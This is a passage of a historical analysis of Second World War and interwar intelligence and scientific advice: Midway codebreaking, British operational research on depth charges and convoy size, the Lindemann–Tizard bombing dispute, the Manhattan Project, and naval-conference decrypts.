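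*The Inside Story of the Battle of Midway* (Safford, 2020) gives the argument for preparing even if Rochefort was wrong. If no attack came on 3 June, the navy might look silly, but its ships would have time to refuel and return to their stations. If the attack came and the navy was not ready, it would have another Pearl Harbor. This argument works better for a mistake about the date than for one about the place, because if the Japanese had gone to Fiji instead, the American carriers would have been thousands of miles away.

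Nimitz also risked his carriers. King suspected that the Japanese wanted to trap the fleet, and told Nimitz to wear the enemy down without exposing the carriers unduly. *What WAS Nimitz Thinking?* (Parshall, 2022) finds that Nimitz would have fought as many as five Japanese carriers with two of his own if the Yorktown had not been ready.

Nimitz reduced the risk by using intelligence to hide his carriers' movements from the Japanese. Decrypts showed that they planned to send seaplanes over Pearl Harbor, refuelling them from submarines at a remote reef. Nimitz had the reef patrolled, and when a Japanese submarine found an American ship anchored there, the Japanese cancelled the flight, which might have revealed that the carriers had left. Meanwhile, a cruiser and a seaplane tender in the Coral Sea exchanged radio messages like those carriers send, and Japanese traffic analysts told Yamamoto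 that an American carrier force was still there.

### Three carriers against four

A simple model shows why surprise was so valuable. Wayne Hughes, an American naval tactician, studied the carrier battles of the Pacific war and suggested that one carrier's air group could, on average, sink or cripple one enemy carrier per strike. *Revisiting the Battle of Midway* (Bongers and Torres, 2017) describes how he applied this rule to the battle.

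Suppose each carrier can disable one enemy carrier per strike, and three American carriers strike four Japanese ones before the Japanese are ready. They disable three. The remaining Japanese carrier strikes back and disables one American carrier, and the other two American carriers then disable the last Japanese one. Under the same rule, changing the order of the strikes or the number of carriers gives very different results.

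| American carriers | Japanese carriers | Who strikes first | American carriers left | Japanese carriers left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | United States | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | both together | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | Japan | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | both together | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | United States | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | United States | 0 | 3 |

Striking first helps the Americans more than a fourth carrier would, which would only turn a defeat into mutual destruction. But without the Yorktown they strike first and still lose, so on this rule the forecast would have been useless without the crews that repaired the ship.

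The first row exactly matches the real losses of one American carrier and four Japanese. This only weakly supports the rule, because Hughes derived it from the same war. The match also depended a lot on luck. In the first strike, the Hornet's air group disabled no carriers, the Yorktown's one and the Enterprise's two.

The model leaves out fighters, anti-aircraft guns, scouting and the 127 aircraft based on Midway. It also assumes that every carrier can use its whole air group against enemy ships, whereas Nagumo had sent nearly half of his aircraft to bomb the atoll. Bongers and Torres estimate that this reduced his four carriers to the strength of two. If four Japanese carriers can disable only two American ones, a simultaneous exchange of strikes leaves one carrier on each side, instead of one Japanese carrier and no American ones.

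Bongers and Torres reached much the same result with a more detailed model, which included interception and the chance of a hit. They ran 100,000 simulations of each scenario. When both sides struck at once, Japan lost three or four carriers on average and the United States two. Their conclusion that Japan could never have won is too strong, because they set the model's parameters so that the average outcome would match the real one. If the Americans were lucky, that luck is built into the average. They also did not simulate a Japanese first strike, which they concede would have given Japan a chance.

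### What the forecast did not supply

The forecast brought the American carriers to the right part of the ocean, but their aircraft still had to find and hit the Japanese carriers. After the last attack from Midway that morning, Nagumo turned north, so he was not where the American pilots expected him. The Hornet's 35 dive-bombers searched to the south and missed him. Clarence McClusky, leading the dive-bombers from the Enterprise, turned north. He saw a Japanese destroyer hurrying to catch up after staying behind to attack an American submarine, and followed it to Nagumo's carriers.

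The torpedo squadrons had already attacked. Those from the Hornet and the Enterprise had no fighters to protect them, and the Yorktown's had only six. Of the 41 torpedo planes from the three carriers, only six returned, and none had scored a hit. This sacrifice was unplanned and happened because the Americans were unable to coordinate a strike from several carriers. But these attacks and the earlier ones from Midway kept the Japanese carriers dodging and launching fighters, which delayed their own strike. At about 10:20 the dive-bombers from the Enterprise and the Yorktown happened to arrive together, and within minutes they had set three carriers on fire. Planes from the fourth, the Hiryu, damaged the Yorktown so badly that its crew abandoned it. American dive-bombers crippled the Hiryu that afternoon.

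Japanese mistakes also helped the Americans. Wirtz (2026), in *Was the Battle of Midway Won or Lost?*, thinks that accounts of Midway as an intelligence success have drawn attention away from these mistakes. The Japanese brought four large carriers instead of six, although they might have made up the number by delaying the operation or by not sending two smaller carriers to the Aleutians. Nagumo sent out few scouts. He also went against Yamamoto's instructions by ordering his reserve aircraft to rearm for a second attack on Midway before he knew that any American carriers were near.

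The Japanese also had warnings. Their traffic analysts noticed that 72 of 180 messages from Pearl Harbor were marked urgent, and suspected that an American force was at sea. Yamamoto did not pass this on to Nagumo, either because he would not break radio silence or because he assumed Nagumo had heard it from Tokyo. Munson (2016), in *The Battle of Midway*, reports more recent research suggesting that Nagumo did receive intelligence from Tokyo on the way to Midway but failed to change his plans. In a war game before the battle, the officer playing the Americans had done almost exactly what Nimitz later did. The umpire ruled the move impossible and restored the Japanese ships it had sunk.

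### What a defeat would have changed

Nimitz wrote that the battle "would have ended far differently" without early information and with his carriers dispersed, perhaps as far away as the Coral Sea. The Japanese would then probably have taken Midway, but the American carriers would have survived the first few days because they were elsewhere. They would have been in danger later if Nimitz had sent them to recover the atoll and Yamamoto had been waiting. By acting on the forecast, Nimitz therefore exposed his carriers to a risk they would otherwise have faced later, if at all.

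If Japan had sunk all three American carriers, it could have based bombers on Midway and threatened Hawaii, but it would still have been fighting a country that could build far more ships. In July 1940 Congress had authorised a 70 percent expansion of the navy. Yamamoto had warned that year that he could "run wild" for six months or a year but had no confidence in what would follow. Japan could not replace the four carriers it lost at Midway. Only one new Japanese fleet carrier fought in a major fleet action, and an American submarine sank it in that battle.

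Cox accepts that many historians consider Japan's defeat inevitable whatever happened at Midway, but argues that losing the battle would have made it very hard for President Roosevelt to keep giving priority to the war against Germany. He then imagines Germany having time to build an atomic bomb, or the Soviet Union overrunning all of western Europe. The claim about Roosevelt is plausible, but the later scenarios depend on many decisions that nobody ever had to make. The evidence supports the claim that codebreaking changed the result of the battle and probably shortened the Pacific war, but gives little reason to think it changed who won the war.

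### Precise warning and a commander who listens

Midway is Dahl's main example of a warning that worked. According to a review from Air University Press, he argues that governments prevent surprise attacks when they have precise tactical warning and receptive decision-makers. He finds that both were missing at Pearl Harbor. At Midway, Nimitz had warning of the attack's place, date and direction, and he acted on it.

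By Fearon's standard, two battles are too few to show that both conditions are necessary. The battles also differed in other ways, since by June 1942 the United States was at war and Americans already knew that Japanese carriers could cross the Pacific.

The Aleutian half of the operation offers a better comparison, because another American commander received intelligence from the same codebreakers that week. Nimitz sent Rear Admiral Robert Theobald the make-up of the Japanese northern force, its timetable and its plan of attack. Theobald decided the intelligence was a Japanese deception to lure him west, and stationed his main force 400 miles south of Kodiak, off the Alaskan mainland. The Japanese attacked the Aleutians on 3 June, as predicted, and went on to occupy two of the islands. Theobald had only nine cruisers and destroyers, so he might not have stopped them even if he had believed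 the warning. But his case shows that a commander can reject even precise intelligence, which supports Dahl's second condition and Betts's view that decision-makers are the usual weak point.

Nimitz's willingness to listen also made the warning more precise, because he demanded a bearing and a distance from Layton and got them. He had reasons to trust his codebreakers that Kimmel had lacked, since their reports had already guided his carrier raids early that year and his ships at the Coral Sea.

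### The leak and Rochefort's removal

On 7 June the Chicago Tribune and other newspapers reported that the navy had known the Japanese plan in advance. The reporter, Stanley Johnston, had apparently seen Nimitz's final estimate of the Japanese fleet aboard a transport ship. The government took the case to a grand jury, then dropped it after the British warned that a trial would reveal more. The Japanese changed their main naval cipher again on 15 August, only about two months after the previous change. Redman's organisation blamed the article, but nobody knows whether the Japanese had noticed it.

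Rochefort lost his post at Hypo before the end of 1942. Safford recounts the removal together with Rochefort's dispute with Redman and Redman's deputy, Joseph Wenger, whose advice Nimitz had rejected before the battle. Safford had trained Rochefort and helped put him in charge of Hypo, so he was not a neutral witness. The navy later gave Rochefort command of a floating dry dock. It also turned down a recommendation to award him the Distinguished Service Medal for his work before Midway, and awarded it only in the 1980s, after his death.

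## Scientific advisers and operational research in the Second World War

The codebreakers and spies in the earlier cases supplied facts that an enemy was trying to hide. During the same war, scientists also helped their governments by reasoning better about facts those governments already had. Of all the people in these cases, these scientists most resemble a superhuman adviser.

### Scientists at headquarters

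Operational research means using data and mathematics to get better results from the forces a commander already has. In Britain it grew out of pre-war work on radar. The physicist Patrick Blackett formed a research group for the anti-aircraft guns in 1940. In March 1941 he became scientific adviser to the head of Coastal Command, the part of the Royal Air Force (RAF) that protected shipping, and that June he set up a research section there. The Air Ministry's official history, *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963), puts the section's strength at no more than about 25 people, six of whom were or became Fellows of the Royal Society. The section's scientists could study the signals, charts and combat reports in the operations room and recommend changes, but staff officers made the decisions.

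In a 1941 note that the history reprints, Blackett gave a typical problem. A technical department calculates that weapon A is 50 percent more effective than weapon B, but in action A has two successes and B has four. An officer might conclude that B is better, but six successes are too few to settle the question. If crews used both weapons equally often and A really is 50 percent more effective, each success has a 60 percent chance of being A's, and A will still get two or fewer of the six about 18 percent of the time. Blackett thought that serving officers generally had no training in this sort of reasoning, and that more of it would help to avoid "running the war by gusts of emotion".

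### Depth charges that exploded too deep

Aircraft rarely sank U-boats early in the war. The historian Colin Baxter credits Coastal Command with only one before 1942. Its main weapon was a 250-pound depth charge, which exploded at a depth the crew set in advance. The lethal radius, the distance within which the explosion would almost certainly sink a U-boat, was only 15 to 20 feet. Crews set the charges for 100 to 150 feet because they assumed the U-boat would have dived by the time they attacked. A charge that exploded at 100 feet could sink a U-boat 80 to 120 feet down, but not one on the surface.

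E. J. Williams, a physicist in Blackett's section, analysed the attacks up to August 1941. About 1 percent had definitely sunk the U-boat, another 2.5 percent had probably sunk it, and 15 percent had done some damage. In about 40 percent of the attacks, the U-boat was still visible or had been out of sight for less than fifteen seconds. Williams estimated that a U-boat at or just below the surface was about ten times as important a target as one that had been out of sight for longer, because the aircrew knew where it was. Once a U-boat had dived, its position became less certain with every second, so even a charge at the right depth would probably explode in the wrong place. The airmen had therefore chosen a depth setting that suited the U-boats they were least likely to hit.

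The scientists recommended a setting of 25 feet, at which the same charge could sink a U-boat anywhere between 5 and 45 feet down. They also asked for a stronger explosive. A charge's lethal volume grows with the cube of its lethal radius, so a 20 percent larger radius gives about 1.7 times the volume.

Coastal Command could not carry out this advice for most of a year. Its staff already knew that surfaced U-boats mattered most, as a paper of December 1939 had said. But according to the Air Ministry, no available detonating device would work at less than 100 feet, and one that worked at 25 feet did not arrive until July 1942. The Admiralty controlled the supply of explosives and put torpedoes and ships' weapons first, so Torpex, a more powerful filling, reached the aircraft only in April 1942. Timothy Walton, an independent scholar, puts more weight on the long effort to persuade the air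 staff with evidence. That effort may have mattered too, but the charges could not explode at 25 feet until someone had built the device.

The section also advised on aircraft colour. It found that at least 60 percent of U-boats had seen the aircraft before its crew saw them. Many of the aircraft were black, the standard colour for night bombers, and stood out against the sky. Coastal Command had already begun trying lighter colours, and the scientists encouraged this. By the end of 1941 its aircraft had white undersides and sides, and Walton reports that this raised detections of unsubmerged U-boats by 20 percent.

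Between 1941 and 1944, the share of attacks on visible U-boats that sank them rose from 2 or 3 percent to about 40 percent. The new depth setting explains only part of this rise, because Torpex and better training came in over the same years, and from April 1943 many U-boats stayed on the surface to fight the aircraft. In an American version of the story, published by HistoryNet, a change from 75 to 25 feet instantly made attacks five times as lethal. The geometry makes a large jump plausible, but the British figures do not show an instant one. The scientists were also sometimes wrong, as in 1941, when they were pessimistic about a low-level bombsight that later became the only successful one of its kind.

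### Why larger convoys were safer

Blackett moved to the Admiralty in January 1942. That autumn U-boats were sinking so many ships that his group looked for a change to the convoys that the navy could make quickly, without waiting for more aircraft. The Admiralty believed that large convoys were more dangerous than small ones. It preferred convoys of about 40 merchant ships and allowed no more than 60. Its rough rule for the number of escorts was 3 + N/10, where N is the number of merchant ships. Three convoys of 20 ships would get five escorts each, or 15 in all, but the same 60 ships sailing together would get nine. The rule therefore gave large convoys fewer escorts per ship, which made no sense if they were in more danger.

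Blackett's group then checked the losses of the previous two years. According to his figures, quoted in Weapons and Warfare, convoys of fewer than 40 ships, with an average of 32, had lost 2.5 percent of their ships, while larger convoys, with an average of 54, had lost 1.1 percent. The average loss was therefore about 0.8 ships per small convoy and 0.6 per large one.

According to a Naval Submarine League review of Stephen Budiansky's book *Blackett's War*, the statistics came first and another analyst supplied the explanation afterwards. If a U-boat is hunting in the area, the chance that it sinks a particular merchant ship is roughly

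a × b × k / N

where a is the chance that it finds the convoy, b is the chance that it gets past the escorts, k is the number of ships it then sinks, and N is the number of ships in the convoy. Records and interviews with captured U-boat crews suggested that a was nearly the same for large and small convoys. So was k, because a U-boat inside a convoy always had more than enough targets.

That left b, which depended on the number of escorts per mile of the convoy's perimeter. Merchant ships keep a fixed distance apart, so twice as many ships cover twice the area. If the convoy keeps its shape, its perimeter grows with the square root of its area, so doubling the ships lengthens the perimeter by only 41 percent. Six escorts around 40 ships are about as closely spaced as eight or nine around 80. If two convoys of 40 ships, each with six escorts, merge and keep all twelve, each escort has 29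 percent less perimeter to guard.

If a, b and k stay the same, doubling a convoy's size halves each ship's risk. The formula predicts a 1.5 percent loss in the larger convoys, based on the 2.5 percent loss in the smaller ones. The actual loss was even lower, though chance or stronger escorts could explain the difference.

American analysts found much the same. *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping*, a chapter of a US Navy report on wartime operations research, covers 114 convoys that crossed the western North Atlantic between July 1942 and March 1943. Convoys of 10 to 29 ships lost an average of 0.9 ships each, and those of 50 to 69 lost 1.0, although both sizes averaged between six and seven escorts. But the chapter differs from Blackett's group on how a convoy's size affected its chance of being sighted. It estimates that U-boats could see a large convoy from farther away, with the sighting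 distance growing as the cube root of the number of ships. In that case, sailing the same ships in convoys twice as large would reduce sightings by 37 percent instead of 50.

The analysts expected resistance and spent several weeks gathering evidence before they made their case. The Admiralty accepted the advice after what Blackett called "some weeks of earnest argument" and issued new orders in the spring of 1943. The navy had some reason to be cautious, because a mistake would have endangered a hundred ships at once. Blackett tested his confidence by asking himself which kind of convoy he would want his children to cross the Atlantic in.

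The argument took only a few weeks, but the navy could have asked the question much earlier. *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945* (Waters, 2023) describes a mathematical study of convoy defence that a naval reserve officer named Appleyard completed during the First World War. The Admiralty printed the study in 1918 and ignored it. Waters, a Naval Staff historian, found it in the Admiralty's vaults after 1945.

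The delay probably led to the loss of a few dozen ships in the winter of 1942–43 alone. Between August 1942 and January 1943, 94 convoys on the main North Atlantic routes lost 117 of their 3,647 ships. If the Allies had sailed those ships in half as many convoys, each twice the size, they would have lost 43 to 58 fewer, depending on whether the American or the British assumption about sightings is right. This estimate is rough because the Germans could have sent more U-boats against each convoy. By the time very large convoys were crossing regularly, the U-boats had withdrawn from the North Atlantic. One convoy in the summer of 1944 had more than 150 merchant ships and lost none, but the danger was much smaller by then.

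Larger convoys also slowed deliveries, because ships waited longer for a convoy to form and then for a berth. The American chapter gives an example in which ships spend 10 days at sea, plus 15 days in port when convoys have 30 ships or 20 days when they have 90. The round trip grows from 25 days to 30, which cuts deliveries by about a sixth, the same reduction as losing one ship in six.

The advice also depended on how the U-boats fought. *The Strength of the Wolf is the Pack* (Lloyd, MacKay and Price, 2025) examines what the Royal Navy called "browning", in which U-boats stay outside the escorts and fire many torpedoes into the mass of ships. The escorts then offer little protection, and a larger convoy is easier to hit because its ships overlap more when seen from the side. With four times as many ships, each torpedo is about twice as likely to hit one. Lloyd, MacKay and Price simulated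 such an attack on convoy SC107, which lost 15 of its 42 ships to a pack of 14 U-boats in November 1942. In the simulation, 16 U-boats sank 29 ships, or 1.8 per U-boat, compared with 1.1 in the real attack.

The simulation assumes that two groups of U-boats could form up unseen and fire together. This is reasonable for SC107, whose escorts mostly lacked working radar, but less so for convoys a year later. The Royal Navy had studied this attack in September 1940, but the German navy never adopted it. Lloyd and colleagues attribute this to the German navy's lack of operational research, Dönitz's style of command and the glorification of individual U-boat captains.

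### R. V. Jones and the German radio beams

Advice could also move very quickly. In June 1940 Reginald Jones, a 28-year-old physicist in Air Ministry intelligence, concluded from scattered evidence that German bombers were using radio beams to find British targets at night. One captured note mentioned "Knickebein" as if it were a radio beacon, but gave it a bearing. A beacon sends its signal in all directions, so Jones reasoned that Knickebein must be a beam, as HistoryNet explains. A pilot could fly along one beam and drop his bombs where a second one crossed it. The RAF did not think bombers needed such aids, and Jones's superiors were unimpressed. Then a decrypted German air force message mentioned Knickebein along with the German town of Cleves and a position in England.

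On 12 June Jones told a meeting at the Air Ministry about the beams. Frederick Lindemann, an Oxford physicist and Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, had called the meeting to discuss German radar. Some officials still doubted that the beams existed or that looking for them was worth the resources, and the dispute reached the cabinet. On 21 June Jones found a note at his office summoning him to 10 Downing Street, where he arrived half an hour late. According to the NSA, he thought many of the senior officials present had not fully grasped the situation. When Churchill asked him a technical question, he offered to tell the story from the start and spoke for about twenty minutes. That day Churchill ordered everyone to assume the beams existed and gave countermeasures absolute priority. An RAF aircraft found the beams that night.

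Only nine days had passed since the first meeting. Jones persuaded the one man who could overrule everybody else, but his claim was also unusually easy to accept because a single flight could test it. Acting on a false warning would waste a little flying time and some radio engineers' work, while ignoring a correct one would leave German bombers able to find British cities in the dark. The depth-charge advice was just as sound, but Coastal Command needed new equipment to carry it out.

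The countermeasures did not end the threat, because the Germans had other beam systems. In November 1940 one of them guided the leading bombers to Coventry while British jamming was still ineffective against it.

### Lindemann, Tizard and the bombing of German cities

Henry Tizard, a chemist who had led the pre-war committee behind British radar, was among those who doubted the beams. He resigned as an Air Ministry adviser soon after the June meeting but later held other posts. Lindemann became Lord Cherwell in 1941 and remained close to Churchill. In 1942 Tizard and Cherwell disagreed about how much Britain could achieve by bombing German cities.

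The best-known account is in *Science and Government* (1961), by the physicist and novelist C. P. Snow. Wilkie's *Massacre by miscalculation* quotes the main passage. According to Snow, Lindemann circulated a paper early in 1942 forecasting that if Britain concentrated entirely on building and using bombers, they could destroy half the houses in every German town of more than 50,000 people. A longer extract on the website Just Quotes says this would take about eighteen months, to September 1943. Tizard studied the figures and concluded that the estimate was five times too high. Blackett independently concluded that it was six times too high. If they were right, the bombers would destroy only about 8 to 10 percent of the houses. Snow wrote that a survey after the war found the estimate to have been ten times too high.

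In his minute of 30 March 1942, Lindemann estimated from German raids on British cities that a ton of bombs dropped on a built-up area made 100 to 200 people homeless. He expected Britain to build about 10,000 heavy bombers by the middle of 1943, and each to drop about 40 tons before it was lost, for a total of 400,000 tons. Half of that, dropped on Germany's 58 largest towns, would be enough to make 20 to 40 million people homeless. About 22 million people lived in those towns.

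The multiplication is correct but rests on wrong assumptions. In a 1960 lecture in Tizard's memory, Blackett said the main mistake was to assume that every bomber built during those months would also drop all its bombs before they ended. A bomber that left the factory in the last month could not have flown all its missions by then. Lindemann had less excuse for his optimism about accuracy, because David Butt, a civil servant on his staff, had found in August 1941 that only about a third of the crews who claimed to have attacked their target had come within five miles of it.

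Snow's critics have good answers to parts of his story. He misstates the forecast, since Lindemann's minute was about people losing their homes in towns of more than 100,000. More importantly, Lindemann did not start the bombing of cities, because the air staff had ordered it in February 1942 and he finished his minute on 30 March. According to the Canadian official history, Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, sent 234 aircraft to Lübeck on the night of 28 March to demonstrate what his force could do. He chose the town partly because its old timbered houses would burn well.

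He also had support for his numbers. *Minute, J.W. Baker to Norman Bottomley, 2/4/42* (Baker, 1942) compared his estimate of the bombs needed for decisive damage with one by Arthur Tedder, a senior RAF commander, found only slight differences, and agreed that 250,000 tons would be enough. Tizard objected to the policy without rejecting bombing itself. In *Minute, Henry Tizard to Lord Cherwell, 20/4/42* (Tizard, 1942), he wrote that he did not think the policy could be decisive before mid-1943.

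These points show that Lindemann did not invent the policy, but they do not justify his forecast. If bombing could not be decisive by mid-1943, the government had to ask what else the aircraft could do in the meantime. According to the Air Ministry history, Coastal Command's offensive against U-boats had powerful opponents who thought it a wasteful diversion from bombing Germany. *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping* reports that between August and December 1942, threatened North Atlantic convoys had 0.6 ships torpedoed a day with air cover and 1.75 without it. At the lower rate, about 49 fewer ships would have been hit over the 43 days without cover. Air cover averaged only four flights a day. Many bombers lacked the range to reach the middle of the ocean, but transferring a few squadrons that could reach it would hardly have weakened Bomber Command.

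Lindemann's access to Churchill helped him win. The Centre for Scientific Archives' catalogue of his papers shows that he often sent Churchill a minute with a draft for Churchill to sign and forward to the minister concerned. Tizard and Blackett had to persuade officials, who then had to persuade Churchill. But Lindemann also had the support of the RAF's leaders. Charles Portal, the head of the air force, and Archibald Sinclair, the air minister, welcomed his paper because others in the high command were trying to take resources from Bomber Command. Britain also had no army on the Continent in 1942 and few other ways to attack Germany. Lindemann's access to Churchill might not have been enough if the air staff had opposed him.

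The offensive did not decide the war in 1943, and it continued until 1945. It killed several hundred thousand German civilians, and the RAF Historical Society's *Reaping the Whirlwind* puts Bomber Command's aircrew deaths at 55,000. Defenders of the offensive point out that Germany had to keep guns, fighters and men at home to resist it. Tizard had accepted that benefit in 1942 but thought a much smaller offensive would achieve it.

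Waters also accuses Lindemann of overruling the Naval Staff and having it count ships sunk after leaving their escorts as convoy losses. This would have made convoys look less safe than they were, and Waters believes that the navy therefore let too many ships sail alone. If the charge is true, Lindemann distorted the data that every other adviser relied on. But Waters is openly hostile to Lindemann and was not sure that the key document survived, so the charge needs better evidence.

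### From the Frisch–Peierls memorandum to the Manhattan Project

The advice that led to the atomic bomb was about a weapon that did not yet exist. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter he had prepared with the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible and that Germany might be working on them. Roosevelt received it in October and appointed a committee, whose first research grant was $6,000.

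In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, argued in a memorandum that an atomic bomb could be small enough for an aircraft to carry. The memorandum went to Tizard, and the British government set up the MAUD Committee, a group of scientists, to examine the idea. In July 1941 the committee reported that a bomb was feasible and might be ready by the end of 1943. Lindemann recommended the project to Churchill. The report also went to Washington, but the head of the American uranium committee put it in his safe. His colleagues did not fully learn of it until Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist from Birmingham, flew over and pressed them to act.

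The scientists were right that a bomb was possible but far too optimistic about its cost. The MAUD report estimated that a plant to produce the material would cost about £5 million, or $20 million at the wartime exchange rate. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* lists $1.19 billion in spending by the end of 1945 on Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the main uranium site. That is about sixty times as much, although Oak Ridge was a larger undertaking than the plant in the report.

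The US Army took over the work in 1942 and called it the Manhattan Project. On the Nuclear Secrecy Blog (2013), the historian Alex Wellerstein cites a once-secret personnel report that counts 125,310 employees at the peak. Only 22 months earlier, the bomb had been little more than discussion. Turnover was so high that the total number employed may have been around 500,000, according to the Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*. Most of them did construction or factory work. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* compares the organisation to a large construction company, since it bought land, hired contractors and built housing. The National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?* puts the 1945 population of Oak Ridge at about 75,000 and that of Los Alamos, where the physicists designed the bomb, at 6,000.

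The Manhattan Project cost about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945, or $2.2 billion by Atomic Archive's figure. Of the smaller total, 63 percent went to Oak Ridge and 21 percent to Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington State, as another post on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog shows. The remaining 16 percent went to all the other sites and research, including Los Alamos. The United States could afford the project during the war because it cost about a third of what the country spent on tanks.

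The first test took place in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, almost six years after Einstein signed the letter and four years after the MAUD report. Bombs destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August. Fear of a German bomb had prompted the letter, but Germany had surrendered in May without coming close to building one. The physicists had reasoned well about uranium, but they had no reliable information about the German programme.

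In 1941 Britain had the best advice on building an atomic bomb but could not use it alone. It had started its own programme, called Tube Alloys, but could not spare the factories or labour while it was fighting Germany, and the American project absorbed the British one. The Soviet Union stole secrets from the American project but still had to build its own industry before it could test a bomb in 1949.

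## Reading other governments' messages in diplomacy

An information advantage should help most directly in bargaining. A diplomat who learns the least that a rival will accept can use that knowledge at the next meeting by refusing to offer more. By contrast, governments had to build new devices and factories before they could use the scientists' advice on depth charges and the atomic bomb.

John Ferris, the historian who thinks Hinsley overrated Ultra, makes a similar argument about diplomacy. In *Issues in British and American Signals Intelligence, 1919-1932* (Ferris, 2015), he writes that most diplomatic intelligence is either good information about minor matters or information that nobody can use. Bargaining is an exception because every party has to act on the same issues.

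### The value of a rival's lowest terms

Suppose a negotiator can accept a compromise now or hold out for something better. Let v be the extra value of the better terms, c the loss if the talks collapse instead of ending in the compromise, and q the probability that the rival will give way. Holding out is worthwhile if

q × v > (1 − q) × c

If v is 1 and c is 4, the negotiator should hold out only if q is above 80 percent. A negotiator who puts q at 70 percent would settle, but would hold out if a decrypt raised that estimate to 95 percent. One who already put q at 85 percent would hold out with or without the decrypt, which would only make the waiting easier.

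Reading the other side's messages is of little use if no terms would satisfy both sides. At the 1927 Geneva naval conference, Britain could read the main American and Japanese codes, but the talks still collapsed. Britain wanted a level of cruiser strength that no American government would pay to match.

### The Washington Naval Conference, 1921–22

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan were competing to build battleships, and Japan was spending as much as a third of its national budget on warships. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington on 12 November 1921 by proposing that the three countries stop building battleships for ten years and scrap 78 ships between them. This would leave their fleets in a ratio of 10:10:6.

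The Japanese navy had calculated that it needed at least 70 percent of American strength to win a war in the western Pacific. The US Navy's estimate was similar, according to *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (Nakatani, 2021). The two sides were arguing over a seventh of the fleet Japan wanted, and naval officers on both sides thought the difference might decide a war.

Herbert Yardley ran a small American codebreaking bureau in New York, later known as the Black Chamber. Earlier Japanese codes had replaced words and syllables with groups of two or four letters, which clerks ran together into blocks of ten. In 1921 Japan introduced a code that also used three-letter groups, so anyone who cut the blocks into twos and fours got nonsense. Yardley wrote in his book that his staff were reading new telegrams within forty days. He was boastful, but an army officer who reviewed the book in 1931 found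 its basic facts correct. According to the U.S. Army, the bureau deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages over a few months.

Markle (1985), in *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference*, follows the messages day by day. On 17 November Japan's chief delegate, Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, told Japanese reporters that a 10:7 ratio was absolutely necessary, then a few hours later that Japan should have "slightly greater than sixty per cent". On 28 November Yardley's bureau intercepted new instructions from Tokyo. The delegation was to avoid a clash with the Americans and British, and to try for 10:7, then for 10:6.5. If that failed, it could accept 10:6, provided Japan kept its new battleship Mutsu and the powers reduced or froze their fortifications in the Pacific. Tokyo wanted, if at all possible, to avoid Hughes's original proposal of 10:6 without these conditions.

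Kato kept defending 10:7 in meetings with Hughes and the chief British delegate, Arthur Balfour. Decrypts also showed that the Japanese government had arranged some of the outcry in Japan, as it told the delegation it had "guided certain suitable Japanese newspapers". Around 10 December Tokyo gave up 10:7. By the 15th the three men had agreed on 10:6, with Japan keeping the Mutsu and a freeze on fortifications in places such as Guam, the Philippines and Hong Kong.

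Japan therefore got both of its conditions, although Hughes had reason to think it might settle for less. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* explains that he expected Congress to refuse the money for Pacific bases anyway. So he gave up bases the United States was not going to build, and in return Japan gave up something it badly wanted to keep.

### Whether Japan would have yielded anyway

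According to American Heritage, Yardley compared the conference to stud poker, which is not very difficult when you know your opponent's hole card. But the instruction of 28 November shows that Japan was ready to yield to a firm opponent whether or not anyone read its messages. The decrypt could have changed the outcome only if Hughes would not have stood firm without it.

Hughes probably would have stood by his original proposal without the decrypts. On 27 November, the day before the instruction, he told the American ambassador in Tokyo that he would do so. The ambassador had already reported, from ordinary conversations with Japanese leaders, that there was no reason to make great concessions to Kato. The New York Times had also guessed Japan's real terms. A telegram sent from Tokyo on 19 November had listed fallback positions that went no lower than 10:7, so if Hughes had relied on the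 decrypts alone, it would have given him a reason to give in. Markle concludes that Hughes mainly used the decrypts to confirm a plan he had already made.

Yardley's biographer, David Kahn, disagrees and thinks the decrypt gave Hughes the fortitude to force the concession, according to *Gambler, thief and rotter, but no traitor* (2005), a sceptical review in Times Higher Education. Kahn may have a point, because Hughes had to wait another two weeks while Balfour worried that the conference might fail. Hughes's estimate of q was probably already above the inequality's threshold, and the decrypt made him surer. Nedved (2023) credits the bureau with a similar success at about the same time over the Pacific island of Yap, where important undersea cables met.

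The ratio was also worth less than it seemed. Kato warned Tokyo that if the conference failed, a building race would leave Japan with less than 60 percent. Ferris agrees that Japan, the weakest of the three, gained the most from the naval terms. The United States scrapped more ships than any other country and then chose not to build as many as the treaty allowed.

Britain could read both American and Japanese codes in 1921, but it learned little because the important telegrams crossed the Pacific on cables it could not tap. Britain hosted the London Naval Conference of 1930 and read every delegation's messages. Robert Craigie, its chief negotiator, knew what the Japanese and Americans would each accept. He secretly suggested to the Japanese that the Americans put off building three of their eighteen heavy cruisers, and both sides agreed to this compromise.

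But decrypts also alarmed the British by revealing how strongly the Japanese navy opposed the deal. Britain and the United States had their ambassadors urge the government in Tokyo to accept, which it would have done anyway, and the Japanese press found out. The British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, had in any case conceded much of Britain's naval position to the Americans before the conference began. Ferris describes the result as excellent intelligence "harnessed to mediocrity in policy".

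### The Zimmermann telegram, 1917

A government can also gain from a rival's message by publishing it. On 16 January 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, sent his ambassador in Washington a telegram to forward to Mexico. Germany was about to begin unrestricted submarine warfare. If this brought the United States into the war, Zimmermann offered Mexico an alliance and the return of territory it had lost to the Americans in the 1840s.

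Britain cut Germany's Atlantic cables in 1914, as the National WWI Museum and Memorial's *Zimmermann Telegram* explains, so German diplomats had to use other countries' lines. Zimmermann sent his telegram over the American government's diplomatic cable, which Washington had opened to the Germans to help peace talks and which passed through Britain. Room 40, the Admiralty's codebreaking section, soon decoded part of the text. *The Zimmermann Telegram and Room 40* (2017) reproduces an early version, which has gaps but includes the submarine campaign and the proposed alliance.

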